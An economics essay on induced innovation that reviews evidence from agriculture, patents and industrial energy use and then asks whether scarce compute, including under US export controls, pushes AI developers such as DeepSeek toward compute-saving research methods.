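Support for induced innovation is weakest in US agriculture, where economists have tested the idea for decades. *Induced Innovation in U.S. Agriculture* (Liu and Shumway, 2009) applied three statistical methods to state-level data and found little support with any of them. *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and U.S. Public Agricultural Research* (Cowan, Lee and Shumway, 2015) provides further evidence against a strong response of innovation to input prices.

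The main objection to such tests is that they often ignore how much research an invention takes. Suppose a farm spends $100 each on fertilizer and labor, so that saving 1% of either is worth $1. Saving 1% of fertilizer takes three units of research, and saving 1% of labor takes one. If the price of fertilizer doubles, the return on fertilizer research rises from $0.33 to $0.67 per unit, but labor research still returns $1. Researchers who can choose only one project will continue to work on saving labor. In a test based only on prices, this would count as evidence against induced innovation, even though the price change doubled the return on fertilizer research.

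The same omission can also produce false evidence that prices drive innovation. If a scientific discovery makes it easier to use less fertilizer just as the price of fertilizer happens to rise, the higher price will appear to have caused the resulting innovation.

Patent studies usually try to solve this problem by including the knowledge stock, but a large stock can make the next invention either cheaper or more expensive. Ley and colleagues found that industries with more green knowledge filed more green patents, whereas Crabb and Johnson found a strong negative relationship for cars. Popp's citation measure comes closer to measuring the cost of the next invention.

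Agriculture may also be a poor guide to private research. Public research stations don't earn more when farmers save on an expensive input, so they have less reason than firms to respond to prices. The negative results still show that scarcity does not redirect research automatically. For that to happen, whoever decides what researchers work on must either pay for the scarce input or be able to sell a way to save it.

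### Comparing the estimates

The table brings together the patent studies. The elasticities for cars are calculated from Crabb and Johnson's coefficient at the average oil price.

| Study | Source of variation | Sample | Lag | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ley and colleagues | Energy prices across industries | 18 countries, 1980–2009 | Five-year average; larger effect at longer lags | 0.34 (count), 0.48 (ratio to other patents) |
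| Crabb and Johnson | US oil price by month | US car patents, 1980–1999 | Median about 7 months | About 0.24 or 0.54 |
| Aghion and co-authors | Fuel prices and taxes | Car patents, 1978–2007 | 1 year | Clean patents up, dirty patents down |
| Dugoua and Gerarden | Gas prices across countries | 110,454 clean-energy inventors | Mostly within 1 year | 0.5–0.65 over three years |
| Bastianin and colleagues | Prices of individual minerals | 20 minerals or groups, 1981–2020 | Mostly in year 3 | 0.17; 0.32 since 2000 |
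| Alfaro and colleagues | China's 2010 export restrictions | Industries by use of rare earths | After 2010 | More innovation in exposed industries |
| Bloom and co-authors | 2020 lockdowns | US patent applications | Within 8 months | Share more than doubled |

An elasticity between 0.2 and 0.6 means that a lasting doubling of the price raises patenting in the field by about 15–50%. Hanlon's threefold increase followed a much more severe shock. The modern figures also measure different things. Dugoua and Gerarden's main estimate covers people already in the field, while Bastianin and colleagues measure a share of all patents that mention critical minerals.

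The lags are even harder to compare, because each team decided in advance how far back prices could matter. Crabb and Johnson allowed for lags of up to two years and found a response within months. Bastianin and colleagues allowed for up to three years and found most of the response in the third. Experienced inventors seem able to change what they file within one to three years. These estimates give little evidence of how long the response continues after that.

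None of the fuel and mineral studies with an elasticity in the table tests for publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to favor statistically significant results. The usual test is whether less precise studies report larger effects, but that requires many estimates of the same quantity. Bias is a concern because the main estimates of Ley and colleagues, Crabb and Johnson, and Bastianin and colleagues are only 2 to 2.5 times their standard errors, close to the usual threshold for significance. Ley and colleagues also chose a main estimate that is higher than several of their alternatives. Three studies can't establish a bias, but if there is one, the typical elasticity is probably nearer the bottom of the range than the top.

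## From new inventions to lower use of the input

A rise in patents does not reduce use of the input until firms turn the inventions into products and others adopt them. If the saving depends on a new machine, buyers may wait until their old one wears out.

Adoption usually follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as few possible buyers remain. Popp's 2003 review describes two explanations. Firms may adopt late because they have not heard of the technology, and news of it spreads from existing users. Or firms may benefit by different amounts, so those with less to gain wait until the technology becomes cheaper or better. If the second explanation is right, an expensive input should speed up adoption, because each firm saves more by switching. Earlier research covered in the review fits this. US electric utilities adopted more fuel-saving technology when fuel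 cost more. Builders also put more insulation in new homes when energy was expensive, although installation cost mattered more.

### Energy use in 13 industries

In *The effect of new technology on energy consumption*, Popp (2001) estimated how much new inventions reduced energy use in 13 energy-intensive US industries. He concluded that induced innovation accounts for about one-third of the change in energy use after a price change, and substitution for the other two-thirds.

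He first had to find out which industries use which patents. Canadian patent examiners used to record an industry of use for every patent, and a database called the Yale Technology Concordance uses their records to calculate the probability that a patent in a given class is used in a given industry. For example, the aluminum industry uses 76% of the patents in one class of aluminum-production methods, so ten new patents in that class add 7.6 to the industry's count.

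He then combined each industry's patents into a knowledge stock, K:

K = Σ e^(−β₁s) × (1 − e^(−β₂(s+1))) × PAT(s),

where PAT(s) is the number of patents from s years ago. As in his citation model, β₁ is the rate of decay and β₂ the rate of diffusion. In Popp (1998), a working paper with the same title, the median rates across industries were 0.22 for decay and 0.03 for diffusion. With these rates, a patent has about half of its maximum influence in the year of application, reaches the maximum three years later, and is back to about half by the tenth year. In established industries with little innovation, such as copper, both rates were much lower.

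Finally, he estimated how each industry's energy use per unit of output depended on input prices, physical capital and the knowledge stock. Substitution is the effect of the energy price when knowledge is held constant. To find the effect of induced innovation, he multiplied the effect of price on patenting by the effect of patents on energy use.

The table shows the short-run percentage change in energy use after a 1% rise in the energy price, for four industries in the published study. The estimates in the last column use a time trend instead of the knowledge stock.

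| Industry | Induced innovation | Substitution | Innovation's share | Price effect with time trend only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | −0.32 | −1.38 | 19% | −1.65 |
| Copper | −0.02 | −0.24 | 7% | −0.22 |
| Electrometallurgy | −1.83 | −1.60 | 53% | −1.48 |
| Pulp and paper | −0.04 | −0.25 | 13% | −0.31 |

In chemicals, copper and paper, the last column is close to the sum of the first two. This suggests that ordinary estimates of how energy use responds to prices already include some induced innovation, so a forecaster who adds a separate allowance for it would count it twice.

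Electrometallurgy fails this check because its two effects add up to −3.42, while its price effect with a time trend is only −1.48. A 1% price rise also seems unlikely to cut an industry's energy use by more than 3% in the short run. Electrometallurgy's innovation share, the largest in the table, is therefore the least credible.

Industries varied widely around the one-third average. In the 1998 version, patents reduced energy use significantly in eight of the 13 industries. Innovation accounted for only 2–10% of the short-run response in six of these, but more than half in iron foundries and plastic film. In aluminum, glass, metal coating, and rolling and casting, more energy patents were associated with higher energy use, probably because the method failed to isolate the patents' effect. The estimates for each industry use about 33 yearly observations.

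Innovation matters more over time because inventions accumulate. Popp simulated a permanent 10% energy tax and found that in most industries the savings from new technology overtook those from substitution after five to ten years. In chemicals, the savings from new technology leveled off before catching up. The simulation probably overstates the speed, because he generally assumed a price elasticity of patenting above 1, about three times the 0.354 he later published.

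In the published study, the median patent saved its industry $14.5 million in energy over the long run, while firms spent an average of $2.25 million on research for each patent. Much of the benefit went to firms other than the inventor's, so inventors had less incentive to respond to high energy prices than the total savings would justify.

### Energy-saving technology in the whole economy

Energy patents in a few industries can't show whether technology as a whole became more energy-saving. *Explaining Long Run Changes in the Energy Intensity of the US Economy* makes this objection to the work of Popp and of Newell and colleagues. Energy prices may also affect inventions that aren't energy technologies, and some of those inventions increase energy use.

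Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021), in *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity*, avoid the problem by inferring technology from data on the whole US economy. They treat output as the product of two inputs, fossil energy and a combination of capital and labor, each with its own level of technology. If firms pay each input the value of what it adds to production, the level of energy-saving technology is

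A = (q/e) × (s/γ)^(σ/(σ−1)),

where q is output, e is fossil energy use, s is energy's share of output by value, and γ is a constant. Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between energy and the other inputs within a year.

The 2019 working-paper version sets σ at 0.02, which makes the exponent about −0.02, so the second factor hardly matters. Doubling energy's share of output would lower A by only 1.4%. Energy-saving technology is therefore almost the same as output per unit of fossil energy.

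Measured this way, energy-saving technology grew by 0.1% a year from 1949 to 1973 and by 2.54% a year from 1973 to 2009. At the later rate, the output from a unit of energy doubles in about 28 years. Total fossil energy use still rose after 1973 because output grew faster than energy efficiency, but it rose more slowly than before.

### How much depends on low substitution

If σ were 0.5 instead, the exponent would be −1, so if energy's share of output doubled while output per unit of energy stayed the same, measured technology would fall by half. Energy's share did jump when oil prices rose, so this value would imply, implausibly, that the country suddenly lost much of its knowledge about saving energy and regained it when oil became cheap again. With σ near zero, measured technology follows a fairly smooth path.

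Hassler and colleagues find that their conclusions hold for σ between 0 and about 0.05. They estimated σ formally with two methods and obtained 0.054 and 0.005. These low estimates are good evidence that the economy as a whole can't replace much energy within a year.

The measure is weaker evidence that the improvement after 1973 came from invention, because it counts anything that raises output per unit of fossil energy as better technology. It rises when a factory installs a type of insulation invented decades earlier, or when a power company replaces oil with nuclear power, since the data cover only fossil fuels. Growth in services relative to manufacturing would also raise it, but Hassler and colleagues found a similar, somewhat weaker acceleration within manufacturing alone.

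The same issue explains much of the apparent conflict with Popp, who attributed two-thirds of the response to substitution. When a firm buys an efficient furnace that was already on the market, he counts the saving mainly as substitution, while they count it mainly as technology. The short-run estimates still differ much more than this explains. With σ at 0.02, a 10% rise in the energy price reduces energy use per unit of output by about 0.2% within a year, while Popp's estimates of substitution in copper and paper imply about 2.4%. Energy prices change slowly, so his figures may include delayed responses to earlier price changes.

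### The cost of redirecting research

Energy-saving technology improved faster in the 1970s, while technology that saves capital and labor improved more slowly. Hassler and colleagues interpret this slowdown as a result of redirecting research toward energy. In their model, the total amount of research is fixed, so more research on saving energy leaves less for everything else.

They estimate that giving up 0.1 percentage points of yearly growth in capital and labor technology eventually adds about 1.4 points to growth in energy-saving technology. This trade-off is less favorable than it looks because energy is only about 7% of costs in the model's long run. Using 1% less energy lowers total costs by 0.07%, whereas using 1% less capital and labor lowers them by 0.93%. When they estimated the trade-off from slower movements in the data, energy's long-run share was about 14%, which implies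 that the same sacrifice adds only about 0.6 points.

The model assumes that a trade-off exists, so the data can only be used to estimate its size. Most of the relevant variation comes from a single episode, and recessions could have produced the same pattern. A factory that closes in a recession uses no energy but still counts as capital. Output per unit of capital therefore falls while output per unit of energy does not, which looks like a shift toward energy-saving technology.

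Ley and colleagues found that other patents fell slightly as green patents rose, which offers some support for a smaller trade-off. The gains from induced innovation depend heavily on how much other research it displaces. In a climate model calibrated to his own results, Popp assumed that half of new energy research displaced other research, based on US private R&D from 1972 to 1998. Under that assumption, induced innovation increased the net benefit of the best climate policy by 8.3%. The increase was up to 43.6% with no displacement and as little as 2.1% with complete displacement.

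### Equipment with fixed energy needs

Short-run substitution is low partly because a machine's energy needs depend on its design. Economists represent this with putty-clay models. Before a firm builds or buys a machine, it can choose a design that uses less energy (the putty stage). Once installed, the machine needs a fixed amount of energy to run at full capacity (the clay stage). If energy then becomes more expensive, the firm can run the machine less, pay the higher bill or replace the machine.

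*The Effect of Energy Prices on Operation and Investment in OECD Countries* (Steinbuks, Meshreky and Neuhoff, 2009) uses this distinction to separate operating decisions from investment decisions. It divides the capital stock into vintages (equipment from the same period) that have different energy needs.

The distinction greatly affects forecasts. Casey (2017), in *Energy Efficiency and Directed Technical Change*, compared a putty-clay model with a standard model in which firms can immediately replace energy with capital and labor. Both fit the long-run US data. But in the putty-clay model, cutting energy use to 60% of its 2005 level by 2055 requires an energy price, including tax, 273% higher than without the policy, compared with 136% higher in the standard model. With the same taxes in both, the economy would use 24% more energy over a century in the putty-clay model than in the standard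 one.

Fixed designs also help explain why savings can outlast high prices. US energy use per dollar of output fell from about 20,000 Btu before the first oil crisis to between 13,000 and 14,000 by 1986, and it did not rise again when energy became cheap. Replacing the efficient machines would have cost money, and many were better than the old ones even at low energy prices.

Using less of an input per machine may not permanently reduce total use. In Casey's model, a one-time improvement in efficiency cuts energy use at first but also weakens the incentive for further energy-saving research. Energy use later rises above the level it would have reached without the improvement, and cumulative use ends up unchanged.

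### How long replacement takes

Suppose a new machine uses 30% less energy than the old ones, and firms replace 10% of all machines each year, regardless of age. After one year, a tenth of the machines are new and average energy use is 3% lower. After five years, 59% of the original machines remain (0.9⁵ = 0.59), so average use is about 12% lower (30% × 0.41). If firms replaced the oldest machines first, the saving would be 15% after five years and reach the full 30% after ten.

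This calculation assumes that the improved machine is already on sale. If inventors still have to develop it, the development time adds to the delay. The right-hand column of the table assumes that new machines improve gradually toward the 30% saving, as fast as patenting responds to prices in Popp's 2002 estimates (λ = 0.829).

| Years | Saving if the improved machine is already on sale | Saving if new machines improve gradually |
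|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 19.5% | 12.7% |
| 20 | 26.4% | 22.9% |

Half of the patenting response arrives in 3.7 years. Half of the saving would take 6.6 years to arrive if replacement were the only delay, and almost 12 years with both delays combined. The true delay could be longer, because the table leaves out the time between a patent and a finished product.

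How quickly firms replace machines matters at least as much as how quickly new ones are invented. If firms replace 20% of their machines each year, they get half of the saving from an existing design in about three years, slightly faster than the patenting response. At 5% a year, it takes more than 13 years. High energy prices can shorten the wait by making it profitable to scrap inefficient machines early, but a recession can lengthen it by discouraging investment.

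Some inventions avoid most of this delay because they work with existing equipment. British mills altered their carding machines during the cotton shortage instead of waiting to replace them, and the waste from Indian cotton fell within about five years. An AI developer would also not have to wait for new equipment to use a new research method that runs on its existing chips.

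## How AI developers have responded to scarce compute

It is hard to tell whether scarce compute leads AI developers to invent research methods that need less of it, because they publish little about saving compute in experiments. They do publish a good deal about saving it in final training runs and in serving users.

| Use of compute | Example of a saving | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
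| Final training | A model that uses only a few percent of its parameters for each word | Technical reports |
| Serving users | A smaller stored record of the text so far | Technical reports, prices |
| Experiments | A better way to predict a large run from small ones | Very little |

Using less compute for final training does not necessarily relieve a shortage of compute for experiments. Whitfill and Wu point out that a better algorithm improves experiments and the largest training runs in the same proportion. If a developer uses the whole gain to build a more powerful model, it can run no more experiments near that model's scale than before.

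Compute savings from serving models carry over to research more directly, because research also involves running models. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Researchers also use coding agents, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues think running AI researchers still costs less than human researchers or experiments, however.

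### Compute prices in 2025 and 2026

Compute had been getting cheaper for years, but rental prices began rising in late 2025. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the price of a one-year contract for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. That 38% rise roughly matches the rise in the relative price of electricity that air conditioner makers faced, but it took five months instead of more than a decade. Providers had also sold out of chips that could be rented without a long contract, so the shadow price for many buyers was probably above the posted one. Memory prices jumped as well, though SemiAnalysis gives no figures.

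List prices were still rising in the autumn of 2026. IntuitionLabs, a technology vendor, found that Amazon's price for reserved H100 time went from $5.19 an hour in August to $5.97 in October. Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, tracks the median posted price per chip-hour for three groups of chips:

| Chips released | October 2024 | November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 or later | $2.12 | $5.45 | +157% |
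| 2020–2023 | $1.35 | $1.60 | +19% |
| Before 2020 | $1.77 | $1.06 | −40% |

The top row exaggerates the increase, because some chips in that group, such as Nvidia's B300, were not yet on the market in October 2024. Newer chips also do more computation per hour, so a higher hourly price doesn't necessarily mean computation became more expensive. The H100 contract price avoids both problems, so it is better evidence of scarcity. That price began to rise only in late 2025, so it is too early to learn much about invention from this episode.

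### The US export controls

Chinese developers faced a shortage earlier. In October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The government closed loopholes and tightened the rules in October 2023 and December 2024, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The table lists these dates alongside the compute-saving methods of DeepSeek, the Chinese developer best known for them.

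| Year | US controls | DeepSeek's methods |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | First controls (October) | – |
| 2023 | Tighter rules (October) | – |
| 2024 | Tighter rules (December) | DeepSeekMoE, which activates a small part of the model at a time; the V3 model |
| 2025 | – | DeepSeek Sparse Attention, in V3.2 |
| 2026 | – | Compressed attention, in V4 and V4.1-Flash |

The controls limited quantities rather than setting a price, and nobody knows how much they raised the shadow price of compute in China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how Chinese firms stockpiled chips and used cloud services to get around the controls. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), which focuses on the technology company Tencent, presents evidence that major Chinese firms still obtained restricted chips, while others trained leading models on weaker chips that remained legal. Estimates of China's total computing power are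 also rough, and the database behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covers only 10–20% of it.

Chinese developers had less compute than their American rivals. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025. MiniMax and Z.ai together spent $357 million over roughly comparable 12-month periods, according to Denain and Wu. But both are much smaller companies, and on that budget they would have been short of compute even without export controls.

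### Two of DeepSeek's methods

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the V4 models, describes a way to process long texts with less compute. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. To produce each new token, a standard model compares it with every earlier one, using stored data about each. Doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the total number of comparisons.

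Compressed sparse attention reduces this work in three steps:

1. The model merges the stored data for each group of neighboring tokens into one entry, using weights it learned in training.
2. A small component scores all the entries for relevance, using very low-precision arithmetic to keep this cheap.
3. The model makes the full comparison only with the highest-scoring entries, plus the most recent tokens in uncompressed form.

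If the model merges a million-token text in groups of four, it gets 250,000 entries. It scores these using little compute and keeps the best 1,000, so it makes about 1,000 full comparisons instead of a million. Other layers of the V4 models compress the text much more heavily and skip the selection.

DeepSeek estimates that, at a length of a million tokens, the larger V4 model needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the storage that V3.2 needed. The savings are smaller for short texts. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) continues this work and emphasizes lower deployment costs, so both reports are mainly about serving users.

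The second method deals with slow connections between chips. V4 is a mixture-of-experts model, made up of many subnetworks ("experts"), and it sends each token to only a few of them. The larger V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion, about 3%, for each token. The experts are on different chips, so data has to travel between chips at every layer, and the chips may be idle until it arrives.

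DeepSeek splits the experts into small groups called waves. While the chips compute one wave, the data for the next wave is already on its way. This hides the travel time completely as long as

C/B ≤ (computation needed)/(data sent),

where C is a chip's computing speed and B is the speed of its connection. For the larger V4 model, the right-hand side is 6,144 operations per byte. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second therefore needs a connection of about 163 gigabytes a second, and a faster one adds little. DeepSeek reports that the method made models run 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast in general use, and up to 1.96 times as fast in time-sensitive work such as generating attempts for reinforcement learning. Savings of that last kind do reach experiments.

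### Did the controls cause these methods?

The second method offers the best case for a causal link because it makes slow connections between chips more tolerable. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, which Nvidia designed to comply with the export rules. That chip has the same peak computing speed as the H100 but slower connections. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) presents compute-efficient models and software more generally as adaptations to the controls. The timing also fits. DeepSeek's first methods appeared within about two years of the controls, and experienced inventors in the patent studies often responded within one to three years.

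Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that developers short of compute have more reason to try risky ideas that could save a lot of it, since they lose less than developers with much larger training runs if an idea fails.

Several facts weaken the case that export controls led DeepSeek to find ways to save compute. DeepSeek began work in 2023, after the first controls, so it has no earlier work to use as a comparison. *DeepSeek-V4* opens with a different motive, the amount of computation needed to process long texts, which affects developers everywhere. Its methods also draw on work by others. One ingredient of its attention system dates from 2019, three years before the controls, and the report credits other groups with similar ways of overlapping computation and communication.

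Developers with plenty of compute have also innovated. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Google developed scaling laws (which predict how performance improves with more compute), reasoning models and modern language models based on the Transformer design. It expects developers with little compute to innovate more slowly, if anything, because they can run fewer experiments. Scarce compute may therefore give researchers more reason to look for savings while making those savings harder to find.

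Some of the efficiency of Chinese models may also come from copying. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute OpenAI used for o1, the first reasoning model, though the o1 figure is speculative. DeepSeek already knew from o1 that such a model was possible. A developer can also train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Epoch AI tentatively thinks this can reduce compute needs several-fold. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and another Chinese developer, Moonshot, of distilling its Claude models. A developer that relies on distillation uses another company's research in place of its own compute, which is closer to substitution than to invention.

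A comparison group would help to separate these explanations. Hanlon compared machines for Indian cotton with other textile machines, and Alfaro and colleagues compared industries that depended on rare earths to different degrees. No similar study seems to compare the papers, patents or models of Chinese AI developers with those of unrestricted developers before and after October 2022. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies in which those affected by export controls spent more on research and filed more patents. However, chip companies' research is mostly about supplying compute rather than reducing the need for it.

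Denain and Wu provide the closest comparison of AI developers, which covers how they divide their research budgets. They reason that a developer behind the frontier can skip some experiments by learning from the leaders, so final training runs should take a larger share of its R&D compute. MiniMax fits this prediction, with a share more than twice OpenAI's, but Z.ai's share is only slightly higher than OpenAI's. MiniMax's share also falls from 22.6% to about 12% when they exclude the final runs of its video models. The lower figure is somewhat too low because they could not also exclude the related research spending. Even a clear difference would not show whether a developer had found ways to experiment with less compute or had copied results.

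The controls probably gave Chinese developers another reason to save compute, and may have steered some of their work toward tolerating slow connections. It is unclear how much of DeepSeek's progress would have happened without the controls. Some of the work also makes Huawei's Ascend chips more useful as a substitute for Nvidia's, much as British inventors made Indian cotton more useful. DeepSeek, for example, tested its communication method on both companies' chips.

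### The background trend in efficiency

Any estimate of the controls' effect has to start from how fast efficiency was improving anyway. Researchers measure this as the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that range from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year. The last column shows the effect of each rate if it continued for three years.

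| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5× | 30% |
| Pretraining, frontier models | 2.5× | 6% |
| Pretraining, all sizes together | 3× | 4% |
| All stages of development (2025 estimate) | 3.5× | 2% |
| All stages of development (2026 estimate) | 10× | 0.1% |

Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The wider estimates also cover later stages, where progress may have been faster. Data on training compute have also been poor since 2024, when developers became more secretive. As a further check, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a small model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

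DeepSeek's larger V4 model uses 73% less computation per token than a model from the year before. This 3.7-fold gain is within the range for the whole field. The comparison is rough, because DeepSeek's figure measures the computation used to run a model on very long texts, while the field's measures the computation used to train one. Even so, it means that a large saving at one developer is weak evidence that the developer was responding to scarcity.

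The trend is hardly a response to scarcity either, because most of these gains came while compute was getting cheaper and developers were buying far more of it. Training compute for leading models has grown four- to five-fold a year since 2010. Even when compute is cheap, a more efficient algorithm makes a given budget go further. Much of this progress was therefore autonomous in Hicks's sense, meaning that it was not induced by a change in relative prices.

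### Estimates of substitution between researchers and compute

How strongly a compute shortage would affect research depends on σ between research labor and compute, for which the two versions of Whitfill and Wu's model gave conflicting estimates. For raw compute, they fitted

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant,

where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is pay and r is the price of compute. If developers increase compute per employee a lot when compute becomes relatively cheap, the estimate of σ is high. Compute per employee did rise enormously as compute became cheaper. But developers may have bought more mainly because larger models worked better, in which case the equation gives the price too much credit and σ is too high.

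The second version replaces compute with the number of experiments a developer can run near the scale of its largest models:

E = x × (research compute)/(training compute).

Here x measures how much researchers can learn from small runs. If a run with a thousandth of the compute is just as informative as a full-scale one, x is 1,000. Whitfill and Wu added training compute to the right-hand side of their equation to account for the growing amount of compute that frontier-scale experiments need.

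They repeated both versions with different data and methods:

| Variation | Raw compute | Frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using only pay differences that follow local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The raw-compute version favors substitution, but it does not reliably show that labor and compute are substitutes. Its estimate falls below 1 with different compute prices and is too imprecise to distinguish from 1 when the data start in 2020. Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, which is true only of the experiments version.

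The low estimates are less informative than their consistency suggests. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed that every developer always used a third as much compute for research as for training. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming that the number of frontier-scale experiments never changed.

It also removes research compute from the second estimate of σ. Training compute then appears on both sides of the equation, so the regression shows only whether developers employed fewer people, for a given amount of training compute, when pay was relatively high. An estimate near zero means that headcount hardly changed with relative pay, which is weak evidence that researchers need a fixed number of experiments.

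The same assumption undermines a test that Whitfill and Wu use to compare the two versions. They argue that adding training compute should not change the estimate of σ if the raw-compute version is right, but the estimate fell from 2.58 to about zero. Because their measure of research compute is a fixed fraction of training compute, the estimate would probably have fallen even if that version were right.

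Whitfill and Wu treat x as constant, so neither version allows for innovations that raise x by letting researchers learn more from small runs. If x grew quickly enough, frontier-scale experiments could need less compute even while the largest models kept growing. Nobody seems to have measured how x has changed or whether it responds to the price of compute.

### What Cunningham and colleagues add

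Cunningham and colleagues consider these estimates of σ inconclusive and instead examine the feedback loop as a whole. In their model, AI progress accelerates without any growth in compute or staff if the product of three elasticities is greater than 1:

(return to research effort) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on AI capability) > 1.

They estimate the first at about 1 and the last at about 6.5, so the middle one must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. That means a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests, would have to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

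For comparison, they use a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that Claude models made them four times as productive. The models had gained 16 points over the period, which implies a productivity gain of about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). They consider the fourfold figure an overestimate, so the true return was probably further below the threshold, but they think the return is rising. In a research note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, two of the nine economists behind the paper call the calibration "very loose".

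Scarce experiment compute would reduce the middle elasticity, because a more capable AI adds less to research if researchers can't test more ideas. How quickly the elasticity falls depends on σ, but the model has no value for σ.

The paper also discusses directed technical change, the theory that Hanlon applied to cotton. Efficiency has improved faster for large models than for small ones, which might mean that better algorithms need ever more compute to be useful. As an extreme case, Cunningham and colleagues write capability as

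C = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed at 10, improving A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but improving it further to 20 adds nothing. If T also rises to 20, capability reaches 400.

The same pattern could also have arisen because developers expected more compute every year and so had little reason to look for algorithms that work best in small runs. In that case, they followed the market size effect and worked on methods for the input that was becoming plentiful. Under a lasting compute limit, they might instead learn to make much better use of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. Such methods would probably also need less compute for experiments, because researchers could test them at the scale they plan to use. Cunningham and colleagues leave this possibility to future work, and the past trend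 can't show which explanation is right because compute has never stopped growing.

An experiment by METR offers a little evidence on whether AI labor can find ways to save compute. Researchers had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that many people had already worked to optimize. Human labor costs about $2,500 for each 1% of improvement, according to interviews with contributors. The agents' first improvements were cheaper, but they made little further progress once spending reached a few thousand dollars. This resembles the diminishing returns that Popp found in energy research. The experiment covered only one task, and the agents' cost curve comes from a single run.

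### The missing measurements

Better estimates of σ would require new data. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, in a November 2025 article listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, argued that the debate needs experiments because its existing data and assumptions are weak. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers could give research teams random amounts of labor and compute and compare their progress. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Doubling only one adds nothing if researchers and compute are perfect complements, while if they are perfect substitutes, the gains from doubling each separately add up to roughly the gain from doubling both.

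No developer seems to have published how much of its staff time and compute goes to compute-saving methods, such as predicting large runs from small ones, or how this changes when compute becomes harder to get. Such a record would be needed to tell whether research has already shifted toward experiments that use less compute, because even a precise value of σ would not show this.

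## What the historical lags imply for saving experiment compute

Without such records from AI developers, any estimate of how their research responds to scarce compute must rely on figures from other fields. Such an estimate can illustrate which assumptions matter most, but it is not a forecast. It requires assumptions about how much scarcer compute becomes relative to labor, how much research effort then shifts toward saving compute, and how long the shift takes.

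### A precedent from climate economics

Popp used his patent estimates in a similar way when he built ENTICE, a model of climate policy with induced innovation. He added a fossil fuel sector and an energy research sector to DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the world economy and the climate. A carbon tax in ENTICE encourages energy research, and the resulting knowledge makes it cheaper to cut emissions. Popp's empirical work guided his assumptions about how research responds to prices, how its returns diminish and how much society gains from it.

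In the model, research responded quickly to the tax, but the benefits came slowly. For years, the policy's net benefit was smaller with induced innovation than without it, because energy research displaced other valuable research before its own results had accumulated. The net benefit was larger with induced innovation only by 2125. Even after 100 years, induced innovation had changed the average global temperature by less than 1%. It mainly made much the same emission cuts cheaper.

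The displacement of other research mattered more under a stricter policy. Removing displacement raised the net gain by 46% when Popp held global emissions at their 1995 level, but by only 14% under the policy with the greatest net benefit, which cuts emissions more gradually. A severe compute shortage might create a similar problem. Compute-saving work would displace few researchers because AI labor would be plentiful, but it would use experiment compute that other projects also need.

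*ENTICE-BR* (Popp, 2006) added an alternative energy technology to the model. Having the alternative raised welfare more than induced innovation did. It also raised welfare without any climate policy, so estimating a policy's effect required carefully working out what would have happened without the policy. An estimate of how scarce compute affects AI innovation needs to do the same, because algorithms were becoming more efficient long before compute became scarce.

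### How much scarcer compute would become

The shadow price of compute follows from the production function that Whitfill and Wu use for AI research:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

where F is research effort, K is research compute, L is labor and γ is the weight on compute. The derivative of F with respect to an input gives the value of one more unit of it. Dividing the derivative for compute by the derivative for labor gives

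(value of extra compute)/(value of extra labor) = γ/(1−γ) × (L/K)^(1/σ).

If labor increases tenfold while compute stays fixed, this ratio rises by a factor of 10^(1/σ). The last two columns of the table show how the value of each input, measured in research effort, changes if labor and compute each start at half of research costs.

| σ | Compute relative to labor | Value of extra compute | Value of extra labor |
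|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 times | 3.3 times | 1/30 |
| 1 | 10 times | 3.2 times | 1/3.2 |
| 2 | 3.2 times | 2.1 times | 1/1.5 |

Most of the 100-fold rise in the value of compute relative to labor comes from labor losing value, since an extra unit of compute adds only 3.3 times as much to research as before. In the oil shocks, by contrast, fuel became much more expensive without a comparable fall in wages.

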